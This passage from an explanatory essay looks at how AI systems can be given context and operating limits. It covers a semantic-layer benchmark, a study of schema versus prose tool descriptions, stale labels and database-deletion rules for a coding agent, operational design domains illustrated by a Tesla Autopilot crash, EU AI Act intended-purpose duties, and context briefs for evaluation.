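| With three added data models, GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.1% | 100.0% |

The first two rows average over two groups of questions. On the eight questions that the original layer covered, both models scored 100% using the layer. On the other three, both scored 0% using the layer, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 70% and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 100% by writing SQL. According to the companion page, dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, these three questions required joins between tables that the layer could not express.

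Ganz and Perigaud, who work for dbt Labs, the company that makes the layer, then had a language model write the additions needed to answer all 11 questions. The scores of 98.2% and 100% therefore show how well a layer works when its designer knows every question in advance. The comparison also does not separate the effect of structure from the effect of the business definitions, which the model writing SQL apparently had to infer.

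*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) came closest to isolating the effect of format. The study described the same tools in prose and in JSON Schema, a standard notation for fields and their permitted values. Both descriptions were generated from one source so that they contained identical information. The agent had to diagnose and fix software faults in 3 to 12 steps.

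| Average per run | Prose | JSON Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in an invalid format | 5.39 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed to run | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% |

The three kinds of bad call total 6.86 with prose and 6.75 with the schema, so the schema mostly replaced malformed calls with well-formed but useless ones. Adding detailed error messages made no difference. But these results come from a single model with 0.5 billion parameters that solved none of the eight tasks. A model that already makes sensible choices might gain much more from avoiding format errors, or it might make so few of them that the format hardly matters.

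Only one of these studies, Sigdel and Baral's, separates the form of the information from its content, and it is too weak to settle much. The others support writing definitions down. The case for structure depends more on what software can do with structured information. Ganz and Perigaud report that the semantic layer returned an error when it could not answer, whereas when a model writing its own SQL failed, it usually produced a plausible wrong number.

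### Stale labels and missing fields

Suppose someone labelled `billing_v2` "production" and `billing_2019` "retired" during the migration, and nobody changed the labels after the rollback. A rule against deleting anything with a production label would then protect the unused database but not the live one. The stale label is worse than the stale wiki page in one respect, because software will apply it every time, while a careful reader might doubt an old page.

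The number of recent connections is safer to rely on, since the software can measure it again before each deletion. Someone still has to update facts that only people know, such as who owns a database or whether the law requires the company to keep it. If each label had an expiry date, the software could stop and ask for confirmation when a label got too old.

*Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a study comparing agents given up-to-date, stale or irrelevant structured descriptions of a system with agents given none. No results exist yet. Such a study could measure how accurate the descriptions must be to do more good than harm.

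Even accurate fields cover only what their designer thought of. If an accountant uses `billing_v2` once a year to prepare a tax return, the rule about 30 days without a connection will allow its deletion. A longer period would fix this case, but it would delay harmless deletions and leave other unforeseen cases unsolved. Dourish's objection to fixed lists of context applies here, as it does to the three insurance questions that the semantic layer could not express. A form can accommodate unexpected cases with a free-text field and a way to reach a person, but ordinary software cannot reliably check what someone writes in that field.

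### Changing the setting instead

When it's too hard to tell a system everything that might matter, people can restrict it to settings where fewer things matter. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, propose this for robots that keep learning after their release. They define a robot's context of use as its environment and the role people give it there. A group of experts on the setting would list the ways the robot might not fit, estimate how likely and how serious each is, and accept the remaining risk, reject the deployment or require changes.

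The changes could be to the robot or to its surroundings. The researchers use the word "enveloping" for reshaping an environment to suit a system's limitations. The engineer's company could do this by moving databases awaiting deletion to a separate server and giving the agent access only to that server. The agent could still misunderstand "the old database", but it couldn't reach `billing_2019`. This approach still requires judgement, because a person would have to decide which databases to move.

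van Lier and colleagues warn that enveloping can create extra work, restrict employees and make a place less accessible. They would avoid it where people do the job better than the machine. Their framework is a proposal without a trial, and they leave its application to systems based on language models for later work.

### The operational design domain of a vehicle

Makers of automated vehicles set such limits in an operational design domain. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines this in its standard J3016 as the conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to function. They can include road type, area, weather and time of day. For example, a system might be safe on motorways in daylight but unable to handle a snowy village street.

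In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 crashed in Delray Beach, Florida, while Autopilot was running outside an operating limit that nothing enforced. Autopilot steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. A truck pulled across the highway, and the car drove under the trailer, killing the car's driver. Tesla had designed Autopilot's steering for highways without cross traffic. This highway was divided, like the intended roads, but vehicles could cross it from side roads and driveways.

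The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2020 report attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it links to overreliance on Autopilot. It also lists as a contributing factor Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. The Board had recommended such limits in 2017, after a similar crash in Florida. Tesla maintained that such limits do not apply to a system that needs constant supervision, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

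That position assumes drivers know the limits and remember them at the right moment. A car with a reliable map could check the type of road and keep the system from engaging on roads outside its limits. This would not prevent every mistake, because a map can be out of date and some conditions change within seconds. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of a human driver ignoring a traffic sign, which a self-driving car may fail to predict even on a road within its limits.

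### Intended purpose in European law

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to declare the limits of high-risk systems in writing. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A high-risk system's instructions for use must describe its intended purpose, expected accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and arrangements for human oversight. Organizations using the system must follow the instructions and monitor its operation.

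The provider must also judge whether the risk that remains after its safety measures is acceptable, considering both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act does not fully determine how to make this judgment.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for choosing job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, including many medical devices. It is therefore too early to know from experience whether the required instructions prevent accidents.

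The instructions can contain only what the provider knows. A hospital could use a sepsis model as intended and still get far more false alerts than the stated accuracy suggests, so it still needs to test the model locally. The engineer's coding agent probably would not count as high-risk under the Act, since general office software work is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Context specification for evaluation

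An organization that buys an AI system has to decide what to test in its own setting. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a method for this. A team interviews the people who will choose, use or be affected by the system, and gathers documents. It turns these people's concerns into defined qualities that an evaluator can measure, then works out how the system might affect each quality and what evidence would show that effect. The result is a document called a context brief.

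Their example is a hypothetical publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants to use AI in hiring rail operations controllers, who do safety-critical work in 20 regions. An outside company's tool ranks the applicants, and a chatbot answers questions about them. The brief would include entries such as these:

| Part of the brief | Entry for the rail operator |
|---|---|
| People and roles | Staff who screen applications, the hiring manager and a representative of operations |
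| Decision points | Staff accept, override or escalate a ranking, and use the chatbot for borderline applicants |
| Constraints | Many applications, little time, and a growing habit of trusting the top-ranked names |
| Possible effects | Overreliance on the ranking; selection criteria that neglect skill at handling disruption |
| Evidence needed | How often staff override the ranking and in which direction, and whether anyone records this |

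The brief helps developers choose a suitable test. They can check the ranking's accuracy on old applications, but that would not show whether tired staff stop reading after the first ten names. Someone would have to observe the staff at work or study a record of their decisions. If the operator doesn't record overrides, it needs to start doing so before the pilot.

A context brief gives context to the evaluators, but that context may never reach the AI system. If the ranking neglects skill at handling disruption, the brief might help someone discover this, but the operator would still have to get the tool changed or stop using it. The example brief sets no maximum acceptable number of unexamined rankings, and Holmes and colleagues state that such briefs do not contain final metrics.

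Context specification has not been tested in a trial. Holmes and colleagues say that a hypothetical case cannot replace observation and that many organizations lack the skills to carry out the process. They also note that the process depends on internal documents, which are often incomplete or out of date. The rail operator's written procedure might state that staff read every application, when in practice they read only the top ten. Interviews could uncover the difference if staff are willing to admit it to a team their managers have hired.
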